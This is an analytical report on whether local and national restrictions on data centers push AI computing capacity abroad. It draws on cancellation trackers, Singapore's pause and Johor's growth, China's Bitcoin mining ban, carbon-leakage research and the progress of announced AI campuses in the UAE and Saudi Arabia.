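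Since January 2024 the Netherlands has barred data centers that both exceed 10 hectares and draw 70 MW or more, except in two designated areas in the north. Smaller projects still need a grid connection, and much of the Dutch grid has no room for new large users. Frankfurt has no ban, but it steers new data centers into designated zones, and developers who request a large grid connection in the city face waits into the 2030s.

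These restrictions add to the high power prices and slow construction that already give European developers a reason to build abroad. They may still choose another European country, as Mistral did with Sweden. Europe also has much less computing capacity than the United States, so a high leakage rate in Europe could move less capacity than a low rate in the United States.

### What the trackers count

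Three organizations publish running totals of American data center projects that met opposition, and their totals differ. Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI security company 10a Labs, counted 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026 and 45 in the second, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Heatmap, a climate news outlet, first published investment figures from its paid tracking service, Heatmap Pro, in *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the climate company Relae, formerly Carbon Direct, counted 16 projects that opponents stopped in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives the value of those projects, apparently from the same data.

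| Tracker | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | blocked or delayed | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | blocked or delayed | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | July to September | cancelled | $130 billion |
| Relae | July to September | stopped by opposition | $64 billion |

Heatmap Pro and Relae cover cancellations in the same three months, but one total is twice the other. A handful of projects could explain the difference. Relae's average is $4 billion a project, while a full gigawatt campus with its chips costs about $44 billion. If only one database included such a campus, that would explain two-thirds of the gap. A quarterly rise or fall in any of these series may therefore reflect one or two very large projects.

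Data Center Watch's headline totals for 2026 combine delays and cancellations. Its first count, published in 2025, listed $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones. If the same split held in the first quarter of 2026, opponents blocked only about $36 billion of the $130 billion. But the split may well have changed since the 2025 count. Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 were canceled.

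All three organizations sell data or advice to companies that worry about these matters, so alarming totals help their business. But the totals may also be too low. Only about 60% of projects disclose what they would cost, and Heatmap's figures leave out some of the projects stalled by the state pauses. No database includes sites that developers drop before announcing them.

More importantly for the question of relocation, a tracker records a loss when a project is cancelled in one county but doesn't subtract anything when the same customer leases space in another. It also can't show whether opposition ended a project or the project had already lost its financing or tenant. Heatmap carefully describes the investments as cancelled "after sustained local opposition", but people who repeat the number are often less careful about the cause.

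### Cancelled, compared with what?

Heatmap compares its figure of $260 billion in cancellations with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend in 2026. That ratio, about a third, overstates the loss in any one year, because a large campus takes several years to build and its announced value covers all of them.

If the announced values include chips, at $44 billion per gigawatt, $260 billion is about 6 GW. If they cover only buildings and electrical equipment, at $14 billion per gigawatt, it is about 19 GW. The true figure is probably in between, since some announcements include chips and others don't.

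Sightline counted 16 GW of capacity planned worldwide for 2026, of which only 5 GW was under construction in February, according to Latitude Media. Most of that 5 GW was in the United States, so Europe and the rest of the world together had less than 2.5 GW. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that the other 11 GW showed no sign of construction. Data centers take 12 to 18 months to build, so much of that 11 GW was unlikely to open in 2026 even without local opposition.

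In nine months, developers in the US cancelled at least as much data center capacity as the whole world had under construction for 2026. This was a large loss of planned sites but a much smaller loss of compute, because developers plan far more sites than they can fill with chips. Data center requests in Texas alone total 427 GW, more than 20 times the higher estimate of nationwide cancellations.

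### Where blocked projects went

Some developers give up a site, as QTS did with the Digital Gateway in Virginia and Diode Ventures did in Henderson County, Texas.

In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a proposed 244-acre site in the village of Caledonia, Wisconsin, because of local opposition, and said it would look for another site nearby. In January 2026 the neighboring village of Mount Pleasant, where Microsoft was already building, approved plans for 15 more data centers. Microsoft had wanted to expand in Mount Pleasant anyway, so not all of this expansion is relocation from Caledonia, but the opposition there didn't push the company out of the county or the country.

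The city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously in August 2025 against annexing the land for Project Blue, a data center campus that would have used a great deal of water. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, switched to a cooling system that needs far less water and pursued the same site under county rules. State regulators approved a 286 MW power supply agreement that December. The objection delayed the project by some months and led to a more expensive cooling system.

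Elon Musk's xAI bypassed the grid by installing gas turbines to power its second data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The turbines are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, so much of the power generation and the dispute over air pollution moved there.

None of these developers announced a foreign site to replace the one it lost. Five cases are too few to estimate how often developers move abroad, and a large cloud company could send its next order of chips to Malaysia without telling anyone. But the known moves were over short distances, as the cost comparison between Texas and Abu Dhabi suggests they would be.

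### What is left at home

On-site power is the most flexible domestic alternative. Mondaq's legal analysis *Texas and ERCOT* argues that Texas has a growing advantage here because most of its grid lies outside federal energy regulation, which makes it simpler to put a power plant and a data center together. A developer with its own plant doesn't have to wait for ERCOT to approve a connection, but it does need an environmental permit for the turbines. Texas had halted those reviews too, so for about three months it was obstructing both grid connections and on-site power. Regulators had resumed the permit reviews by mid-November, according to *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026).

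Data centers could also be built on federal land. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centers and new power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Counties have much less authority to block construction on federal land, but the sites still need transformers, turbines and transmission lines to supply power.

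Developers would have fewer of these options if more states followed New York, or if Texas turned its audit into a lasting limit. A developer refused by one county can build in a neighboring one. But if Texas, Virginia, Ohio and Arizona all stopped accepting data centers at the same time, the remaining states would have to supply tens of gigawatts, and foreign hosts would become much more attractive.

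### Warnings about leaving

AI companies warn that they might have to build abroad. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House science office that a power shortage in the US could force American developers to move their work overseas. In the same submission, it asked for a national target of 50 GW of new power for AI by 2027 and for faster permits. The warning supported the request, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if the government refused.

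Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company's biggest problem was power, and that it could end up with chips it had nowhere to plug in. This is more informative than a self-serving statement, because a chief executive gains little by telling investors that expensive equipment may sit idle. It supports the claim that sites with power are scarce, though it doesn't show that Microsoft would look for them abroad.

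*'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that when New York announced its pause, AI advocates' immediate fear was that other Democratic-led states would copy it, leaving less room to build in the US. Anthropic's behavior also suggests that it wants to build in the US. Eight months after its warning to the White House, it announced a $50 billion plan to build data centers in Texas and New York. If a pause in either state blocks one of those sites, where Anthropic builds instead will be better evidence of whether restrictions push data centers abroad than anything it told the White House.

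## Where did computing go after earlier restrictions?

Governments have restricted data centers and other power-hungry computing before, and in several cases the capacity on both sides of the border is known well enough to estimate how much moved. The most similar case is Singapore, which stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and is a few kilometers from Malaysia, where costs are lower.

### Singapore's pause

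Singapore paused new data centers on state land because they were multiplying on an island with little spare land or power. The government had approved 14 of them on state land in five years, with 768 MW of IT capacity, compared with 307 MW in the previous five, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), an answer to a parliamentary question. The pause stopped both the release of state land for data centers and new development on state land that companies already held.

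Singapore's pause on new data centers barely affected the amount of computing there for the first few years, because companies kept finishing projects that already had approval. Google's third data center in Singapore opened in August 2022, three years into the pause. Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, had only 10 MW of data center capacity in 2021, according to *Johor Bahru* (2025), a note from the property consultancy JLL.

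| Date | Singapore, operating | Johor, operating |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 1,000 MW | 10 MW |
| January 2025 | 1,072 MW | 397 MW |
| End of 2025 | 1,110 MW | 872 MW |
| 2026 | 1,118 MW | 1,110 MW |

The Singapore figure for 2021 comes from the trade ministry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022). The January 2025 figures come from DC Byte's *Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone* (2025), a market research deck. The later rows come from two reports by the property firm Knight Frank, *Data Centres Global Forecast Report* (2026) and *Data Centre Atlas* (2026). The *Atlas* puts Singapore's growth at 21% a year before the pause and under 5% since 2022.

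Singapore's pause on new data centers formally ended in 2022, but the country has stayed nearly closed to them. A pilot round in 2023 awarded four applicants a total of 80 MW. A second round opened in December 2025, and the 200 MW provisionally awarded is well below what companies requested. Fitch, the credit rating agency, expects much of the unmet demand to go to Johor, according to Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026).

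### How much of Johor's growth was relocation?

Calculating a leakage rate requires an estimate of what Singapore would have built without the pause. Data center capacity in Asia and the Pacific grew by 19.3% a year from 2019 to 2024, according to The Sun (2025), a Malaysian newspaper. At that rate, Singapore's capacity would have grown from 1,000 MW to about 1,700 MW in the three years to the end of 2024, some 630 MW more than it had. Johor gained 387 MW over the same period, or 62% of the shortfall. If the regional rate held for another year, the shortfall grew to about 920 MW by the end of 2025 and Johor's gain to 862 MW, or 94% of the shortfall.

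These percentages are probably too high, because they count every megawatt in Johor as a result of the pause. One AI campus there had 240 MW running by January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its developer began clearing the land in June 2023, when AI demand was rising everywhere. Leaving out that campus lowers the 94% to 68%. If half of Johor's growth would have happened anyway, the rate is about 30% at the end of 2024 and 47% a year later.

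Two things could push the estimate up. Some of Singapore's lost capacity may have gone to Jakarta or Tokyo, which the calculation ignores. Singapore may also have lost less than it seems. *MDDI's Response to PQ on Data on Total Number and Load Capacity* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, gives a total above 1.4 GW, probably because the ministry counts more than the property analysts do. If that total is comparable with the 2021 figure, Johor gained more than Singapore lost. A range of 30 to 90% seems reasonable for the years to 2025, with most of the movement coming at least three years after the pause began.

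Counts that include announced capacity are much larger. Borneo Bulletin's *Byte-sized potential* reports that Johor grew from 10 MW to 1.3 GW during the pause. The 1.3 GW probably includes planned capacity, since it cannot all have been operating if Johor had 397 MW in January 2025. DC Byte's *Data Centres in Johor* (2024) put total supply at nearly 1,600 MW, a hundredfold rise in five years, but most of it was still under development. That total includes "early stage" projects that lack something they need to go ahead, such as land, power or government approval.

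### Why Johor and not Batam?

The Indonesian island of Batam is also close to Singapore and has its own special economic zone. In mid-2025 Batam had 8 MW operating, compared with 487 MW in Johor, according to DC Byte's *SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025). Batam's planned capacity was 463 MW, less than Johor already had operating. Both places faced the same pause, so the pause cannot explain the difference between them.

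Johor had its own advantages. AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a study by a regional economic research office, lists Malaysia's plentiful water, low earthquake risk and electricity prices, which are the lowest of Southeast Asia's five large economies. It also lists tax allowances of up to 100% of capital spending for some new companies. Johor is close to Singapore's undersea cables and technicians. Malaysia was also acceptable to both American and Chinese companies as the two countries' technology industries separated. Indonesia, by contrast, lacked a single office for investment approvals, and delays in securing tax exemptions discouraged companies.

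Fulcrum, a commentary site run by the Singapore research institute ISEAS, calls the pause the catalyst for Johor's boom but also credits cheap land and Malaysian construction firms that already knew how to build industrial parks. *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom* (Chai, 2026) traces the causes from 2017 to 2026 and gives more weight to AI-driven events abroad and Malaysian officials' responses to them. Both accounts fit the timing. The pause brought the first operators to Johor, so the state already had builders, substations and customers when AI demand arrived. Some of the later growth is therefore an indirect effect of the pause, but a leakage rate for a fixed period cannot isolate that share.

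### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Computing relocated much faster in 2021, when China banned Bitcoin mining. Miners run machines that race to guess a number, and the network rewards the winner with new coins. Analysts measure mining capacity by the hashrate, the number of guesses per second. They can estimate the world total from Bitcoin's public ledger without relying on miners' reports.

The world hashrate roughly halved between mid-May and early July 2021, then returned to its earlier peak around the end of the year.

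Shares by country are less certain. China still had a little under half of the world's hashrate in April 2021. Its recorded share dropped to zero in July, according to South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reported that the United States led with 37.84% by January 2022. By then, China's recorded share was back up to 21.11%, the second largest.

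If the world total in January 2022 was about the same as before the ban, miners outside China had gained roughly as much as China had lost, a leakage rate of about 100% within a year. But the ban may not explain all of that gain. China's share had already been falling for a year before the crackdown, according to The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded*. Miners elsewhere were also installing new machines that they would have bought anyway, and the price of Bitcoin reached a record in November 2021.

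The zero recorded in July is doubtful too. Cambridge gets its shares from the locations that mining pools (groups of miners who combine their machines) report to it, and miners in China seem to have used foreign proxies to hide where they were. Some of the capacity that appeared to move abroad probably never left China.

### Why an AI cluster moves more slowly

A typical mining machine of the time was about the size of a shoebox, weighed about 15 kg and drew around 3 kW. It needed a power socket, a fan and a modest internet connection. Each machine worked alone, so an owner could unplug a thousand of them, fly them to a shed in Texas or Kazakhstan and switch them on in any order.

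An AI rack draws more than thirty times as much power as a mining machine, needs liquid cooling and is of little use for training until fast cables connect it to hundreds of others. Operators can move the chips, but only to a building with the right cooling and a large power supply. At the Johor campus that Epoch AI follows, about 18 months passed between the start of land clearing and the first 50 MW. Advanced AI chips may also need a US export license, which mining machines didn't.

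Miners also had an unusual incentive to move quickly. Bitcoin pays out about the same number of new coins however many machines are running, so when the ban shut down half of them, the rest earned about twice as much each. A halt on data centers would similarly raise the rent of existing AI chips, but how much would depend on what customers were willing to pay.

A government that banned large AI clusters could spot any that remained much more easily than it could spot cryptocurrency mines. Miners could spread their machines across many small sites, whereas Epoch AI judges the Johor campus's progress partly from how complete its buildings look.

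### Amsterdam and Dublin

In 2019, Amsterdam's authorities stopped new data centers for a year unless a developer had prior approval, then replaced the halt with tighter planning rules. Knight Frank dates a second moratorium to 2022 and finds that operating capacity grew by 17% a year before it and 9% a year after. Capacity across Europe grew by 13.3% a year from 2019 to 2024.

The restriction left Amsterdam with something like 70 to 140 MW less capacity in 2025, too little to trace in a European total of nearly 11 GW. Knight Frank's forecast report gives the city 582 MW that year, which implies about 450 MW in 2022 if capacity grew 9% a year. The city would have reached about 650 MW by 2025 at the European growth rate, or 720 MW at its own earlier rate. The estimate of lost capacity is shaky, since the *Atlas* gives Amsterdam 829 MW in 2026, and the 95 MW under construction is too small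 to explain the jump. Google expanded in Groningen, in the north of the Netherlands, but many companies stayed in Amsterdam for its network connections.

EirGrid, which runs Ireland's transmission system, began restricting new connections around Dublin in 2021 because grid capacity was limited. Data centers still used 23% of the country's electricity in 2025, slightly more than the year before. As in Singapore, projects that already had connections seem to have been free to keep growing. The slowdown is clearer in Knight Frank's forecasts, which show Dublin growing less than any other large European market.

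| Market | Operating in 2025 | Forecast for 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin | 1,266 MW | 1,421 MW | 12% |
| Amsterdam | 582 MW | 756 MW | 30% |
| Frankfurt | 868 MW | 1,168 MW | 35% |
| Paris | 703 MW | 1,215 MW | 73% |
| London | 1,396 MW | 2,429 MW | 74% |
| Madrid | 250 MW | 495 MW | 98% |
| Milan | 186 MW | 490 MW | 163% |
| All of Europe | 10,755 MW | 14,932 MW | 39% |

Over a third of Europe's forecast growth is outside these seven cities. Finland, with cheap power and a cool climate, has 417 MW operating and plans for about 7.5 GW. So growth has spread within Europe, much as American developers tend to move to the next county. The figures don't measure how much left the continent. Europe grew more slowly than Asia or the Americas, but expensive power and slow construction could explain that even without the restrictions in Amsterdam and Dublin.

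### What climate policy adds

Economists have estimated leakage far more often for carbon than for computing. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) pooled 310 estimates from 25 modeling studies. Leakage was typically between 5% and 25%, with a mean of 14%. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed research on systems in which companies must hold a permit for each ton they emit. The mean in that review was higher, at 27%, and the range was −8% to 90%. The review also examined what happened after such systems began.

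Researchers have found clearer effects of carbon pricing on investment than on trade. Chen and colleagues find no statistically significant effect on international trade in goods, based mostly on evidence from the EU's carbon market. But studies of French and German firms found that the EU market shifted investment abroad, particularly in industries that are less capital-intensive or easier to relocate. China's regional pilot schemes also pushed investment elsewhere, at an average carbon price of only about $5 a ton. The investment results can't be converted into leakage rates, because some of the studies count new subsidiaries rather than emissions.

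The Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission limits for richer countries only, had a clearer effect on trade. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) built a database of the carbon emitted in making traded goods, covering 40 countries and 12 industries from 1995 to 2007. They compared trade between countries with and without commitments, controlling for other changes in each country each year. A country with a commitment imported about 8% more carbon in its goods from countries without one. In a separate study, Aichele and Felbermayr estimated that Kyoto cut emissions inside the committed countries by 7% but did not lower their carbon footprints, which also count the emissions behind imports. Taken at face value, this means imports offset the whole cut, a far larger share than in most model estimates, although footprints are hard to measure precisely.

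### Why models and observations disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because modelers usually assume that companies pay the carbon price in full, while for years the EU gave vulnerable industries most of their permits free. Finding little leakage under those conditions is weak evidence about a policy with real costs, and a moratorium costs the project it stops about as much as any policy could.

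The two methods also miss different effects. Many models assume that capital stays where it is, so they leave out new factories abroad, where the observed leakage is strongest. Studies of real trade can't capture effects that reach every country at once. For example, if carbon rules reduce demand for coal and gas, world fuel prices fall and countries without such rules burn more. A study that compares regulated with unregulated companies will mostly miss this.

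Both gaps matter for computing. Building a data center is an investment decision, so the evidence on investment is more relevant than the near-zero result for trade in goods. Chips can play the role of fuel, because if an American moratorium leaves Nvidia with unsold chips, buyers abroad may get them sooner or at a lower price, even if no American company moves any computing abroad.

Electricity is the closest parallel in this literature because, like the output of a data center, it can cross borders at little cost. California and a group of northeastern states put a carbon price on power plants while their neighbors did not. Chen and colleagues' review includes one model estimate of 45% leakage from California's system. Observed data from the American schemes also suggest leakage. Coal plants outside the regulated areas ran slightly more, and gas plants there probably ran much more, though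 the gas estimate is very uncertain.

### Border charges

A border charge makes importers pay for the carbon emitted in making a product abroad, roughly as if it had been made at home. In Branger and Quirion's sample, the mean leakage rate falls from 14% to 6% with such a charge, and comparing otherwise similar scenarios gives a reduction of 6 percentage points. Chen and colleagues estimate a reduction of nearly 8 points. World Commerce Review's *Carbon leakage and international cooperation* says the EU designed its charge, due to take effect in 2026, to prevent leakage.

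Such a charge removes much of the advantage of producing abroad for the home market. It doesn't apply to sales to other countries or stop cheaper fuel from raising emissions elsewhere, so some leakage remains.

A government that wanted to limit computing could put a charge on AI services supplied to customers in its country from foreign data centers, or apply its limits to its own companies wherever they build. This would be difficult in practice because a model's answers arrive over the internet without passing through customs, and users usually can't tell which country they came from. Controls on chip exports avoid that problem because they apply to the equipment before anyone installs it.

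### What range for AI?

The size of the restricted area probably matters most. In Chen and colleagues' review, covering another 10% of world emissions lowers a policy's estimated leakage by almost 5 percentage points, because production has fewer places to go. Singapore lost less than 1 GW and had a willing neighbor with spare power. A small country or a single American state that stops building should expect a similar result, with half or more of the lost capacity eventually appearing elsewhere. For an American state, most of that capacity would stay in the United States.

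Capacity lost to a halt across the whole United States would be far harder to replace. Knight Frank forecasts that North America, nearly all of it the United States, will add 20.9 GW in 2026 and 2027, while the rest of the world will add 12.2 GW. If a halt removed all North American growth and every other country built 50% more than planned, the extra 6.1 GW would replace 29% of the loss. If they built only 10% more, the figure would be 6%. These totals cover every kind of data center and do not account for sites already under construction, so they are only a rough guide to the first two years. After that, the rate could rise a good deal, as it did in Johor.

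Restrictions could push a larger share of AI computing abroad than these cases suggest, because training can run almost anywhere and a company with $30 billion of chips on order has a strong reason to find somewhere to install them. The share could also be smaller. Johor's early operators didn't need US permission for most of their equipment, but foreign AI campuses often do, and a shortage of electrical transformers would delay projects in every host country.

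Short restrictions give developers less time to move computing abroad. New York's governor expects the state's pause to last about a year, which is less time than the Johor campus took to go from bare land to its first 50 MW. In that time, developers could divert chips only to buildings abroad that already had power. But a year is long enough to sign a land deal in another country. When Singapore reopened in 2022, the companies that had gone to Johor stayed and kept building.

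## What has been promised and built in the UAE and Saudi Arabia?

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have announced more than 11 GW of AI data centers, but in November 2026 they were building only about 900 MW of data centers of all kinds. A developer that lost an American site after ordering chips would find little space in the Gulf with power ready.

The UAE had 476 MW of data center capacity operating and 417 MW under construction, while Saudi Arabia was building 486 MW, according to a study by the Gulf's data center industry association summarized in Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026). The six Gulf states together had 1,056 MW operating, slightly less than Knight Frank counts in Johor alone.

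The big AI projects are at very different stages. Capacity is announced once a company or government says it will build it, financed once a lender or investor has committed a stated sum, under construction once building has begun, and operating once the chips are running.

| Project | Announced | Financed | Under construction | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus, Abu Dhabi | 5,000 MW | no public total | part of Stargate UAE | none reported |
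| Stargate UAE, on that campus | 1,000 MW | cost of $30 billion, funding not itemized | first 200 MW, due by the end of 2026 | none reported |
| Humain, all Saudi sites | 3,000 MW by 2030 | grid works for 1,000 MW, chips for 25 MW | some of the Saudi 486 MW | unclear |
| Humain and xAI | 500 MW | no public figure | no start reported | none reported |
| Humain and Nvidia, October 2026 | 84 MW | no contract value | first chips due in late 2026 | none reported |
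| Humain and DataVolt, Oxagon | 1,500 MW | about $5 billion pledged in 2025 | 100 MW | none |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added up.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

President Trump and the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus in May 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5 GW site covering 10 square miles, the largest of its kind outside the United States. Only American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers may use its chips. The two governments presented the campus as a base for serving people within 3,200 km, nearly half the world's population.

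The builder is G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser. G42 backs Khazna, the developer responsible for the buildings and power systems.

Stargate UAE, the first phase, is a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Nvidia supplies the chips, and the other partners are Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, puts the cost at $30 billion, while *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a paid newswire article on IT Business Net, puts it at up to $10 billion. The lower figure is too small to include the IT hardware, which costs about $30 billion per gigawatt.

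The partners describe the intended users differently. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants to sell AI services abroad and has said the campus could reach about four billion people. G42's announcement named no overseas customers, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

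### Is the first 200 MW running?

By early December there was no public sign that the first phase of the Abu Dhabi AI campus had opened, but the deadline had not passed. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported in June that this phase should start before the end of the year. Khazna repeated in September that it would open in the fourth quarter, and the industry study that Al Bayan covered in November still forecast the same.

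The first block should hold about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A cabinet of 72 chips draws about 140 kW, so 100,000 chips need roughly 195 MW, which explains the size of the block. If an opening ceremony takes place in December, only the first rows of cabinets may be running by then.

The schedule after that is much harder to meet. G42 and its partners aim to add 250 MW every quarter, which would complete the 5 GW campus in late 2031. Johor added 475 MW in 2025, so Abu Dhabi would have to build about twice as fast for five years.

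There is little sign of that pace yet. Khazna has 286 MW operating and 360 MW under construction across the UAE, and customers have already taken all of the latter. If the 360 MW includes the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, Khazna is building at most 160 MW of other capacity, which is less than the target for a single quarter. The 360 MW may leave out early groundwork, because Reuters reports that construction of the 1 GW phase began in 2025.

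### The matching investment in America

In return for access to Nvidia's chips, the UAE agreed, according to Reuters, to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centers of Stargate, the joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The White House described the investment as matching, meaning that the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own.

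On paper, each gigawatt in Abu Dhabi comes with another in the United States. The Emirati money probably adds less American compute than that, because another investor would usually fund a good Texas site that has power and a tenant. The money is more likely to fund a site that would otherwise go unbuilt when the developer depends on debt, as CoreWeave does.

Emirati investors also put money into American AI when no matching rule requires it. The Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX raised $49 billion in July for one of the largest AI funds ever, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's version of a Bloomberg report. State-backed investors from the region are also among the leading backers of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX.

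If more American states paused data center construction, the UAE would have fewer new sites to invest in under the arrangement, though it could still pay for chips in existing buildings. The US government would then have to decide whether to delay chips for Abu Dhabi because of an investment shortfall caused by American counties.

### Humain's shrinking first steps

Saudi Arabia has put most of its AI plans in one company, Humain. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns it together with the state oil company Aramco, which recently took a 49% stake. Humain aims for 3 GW of AI data centers by 2030, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Al-Eqtisadiah reports plans for more than 6 GW, presumably over a longer period.

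The steps Humain and its partners have taken so far are much smaller than their first announcements.

| Partner | Original plan | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| DataVolt | 1.5 GW at Oxagon by 2028 | 100 MW expected in 2028 |
| Amazon | up to 150,000 chips in Riyadh | up to 50 MW by 2028 |
| Nvidia | up to 600,000 chips in three years | about 27,000 chips from late 2026 |

The DataVolt project is at Oxagon, the industrial city of Neom, a state development on the Red Sea coast. In February 2025 Neom and the Saudi developer DataVolt agreed on a first phase of 1.5 GW, due to be running by 2028. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that construction has begun on 100 MW, part of a 360 MW phase, and that 1.5 GW is now the target for the whole campus.

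Amazon's plan has also shrunk, at least for this decade. TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2025) reproduced an announcement that Amazon would run up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in an "AI Zone" in Riyadh. At the power draw of a GB300 cabinet, 150,000 chips would need about 290 MW. Amazon now promises 50 MW by 2028, enough for about 26,000 chips, or about a sixth of the original number.

According to Nvidia, its first agreement with Humain, in May 2025, covered up to 500 MW over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips. Six months later, the companies raised the plan to as many as 600,000 chips in three years. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* reports that this figure includes deployments in the United States, so it is not a Saudi total.

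### What customers have signed up for

In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced an expansion of up to 84 MW, or about 27,000 chips. Humain plans to start with Blackwell Ultra chips in the fourth quarter and move to the newer Vera Rubin systems in 2027 (EconoTimes, *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026). Hancock's *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (2026) puts the start of large-scale deployment in mid-2027, so most of the 84 MW is more than six months away.

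An unnamed American customer will get 50 MW of the expansion, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). This may be the clearest case so far of an American company taking AI capacity in Saudi Arabia, although neither the company nor its reasons are public. Fifty megawatts is small for frontier AI and is a quarter of the first block in Abu Dhabi.

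In November 2025, Elon Musk's xAI agreed with Humain to develop a network of Saudi data centers around a flagship site of more than 500 MW, which would be xAI's first large deployment outside the United States. The partners said xAI would both train future versions of its Grok model there and run them for users. They also said xAI would help launch the 35 MW cluster of 18,000 chips from Humain's first Nvidia deal. There are no reports that construction of the 500 MW site has started.

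Humain found its first customer for Oxagon in October 2026, when Nebius, an AI cloud company based in the Netherlands, signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW. That is half of the first 100 MW, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. Either side can withdraw from a preliminary agreement, so Humain still has no firm tenant there. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) says the 360 MW phase will open in stages from the fourth quarter of 2027, while MEED gives 2028 for the first 100 MW.

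Cloud companies are also opening ordinary services in Saudi Arabia. Microsoft said its new region there would open to customers in November 2026, and *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reports that Amazon's was also ready to launch in 2026. Such regions mostly store data and run business software, so they provide little evidence about frontier AI.

Humain and G42 both depend on Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that Huang's personal relationships with Gulf leaders will be hard to replace. Winter-Levy expects Nvidia to honor its existing contracts but announce fewer new ones. Both companies also need US government permission to get the chips. Washington gave them permission for a limited number in November 2025 and has since loosened the terms for the UAE.

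### How much of the Saudi plan has money behind it?

On November 8, 2026, Humain signed two loan agreements worth up to 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million) with Infra, Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund. The two had agreed in January on a non-binding framework of up to $1.2 billion for 250 MW, and the loans cover a little over half of that amount.

According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million of the loans is for chips. The lender says this is enough for about 25 MW of equipment. The other $373 million is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 GW. But by Epoch AI's figures, 25 MW of IT hardware costs about $750 million, so the chip loan would cover roughly 40% of that cost.

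Grid works take years and cost little, while chips lose value from the day they arrive. This is a simpler explanation for the larger grid loan than that of Nexithon Technologies, which treats the loan as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips. The $373 million is less than 1% of the price of a full gigawatt campus, so Humain would waste very little if the chips never came.

Humain's other funding is also small compared with its targets. The sale of the Aramco stake came with 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in contributions for future investment, and in September the company was planning to raise an initial $2.5 billion from other investors. Together with the loans, these sums total about $5.8 billion, enough to build and equip roughly 130 MW, while the 3 GW target would cost more than $130 billion.

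If customers such as Amazon and xAI bring their own chips, Humain would need to pay only for the buildings and power equipment, which would cost about $42 billion for 3 GW. PIF and Aramco could afford that over several years, though they would have to choose it over other projects. The money so far covers a few hundred megawatts at most.

### War damage

The biggest new obstacle in the Gulf is the war with Iran, which began in February 2026. Iran retaliated for American and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at neighbors that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

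Iran has since targeted data centers openly. In April its armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included what they said was a map of the site. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the cluster is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked. In July Iran said it had fired missiles at two Amazon sites in Bahrain, and satellite images showed damage to both.

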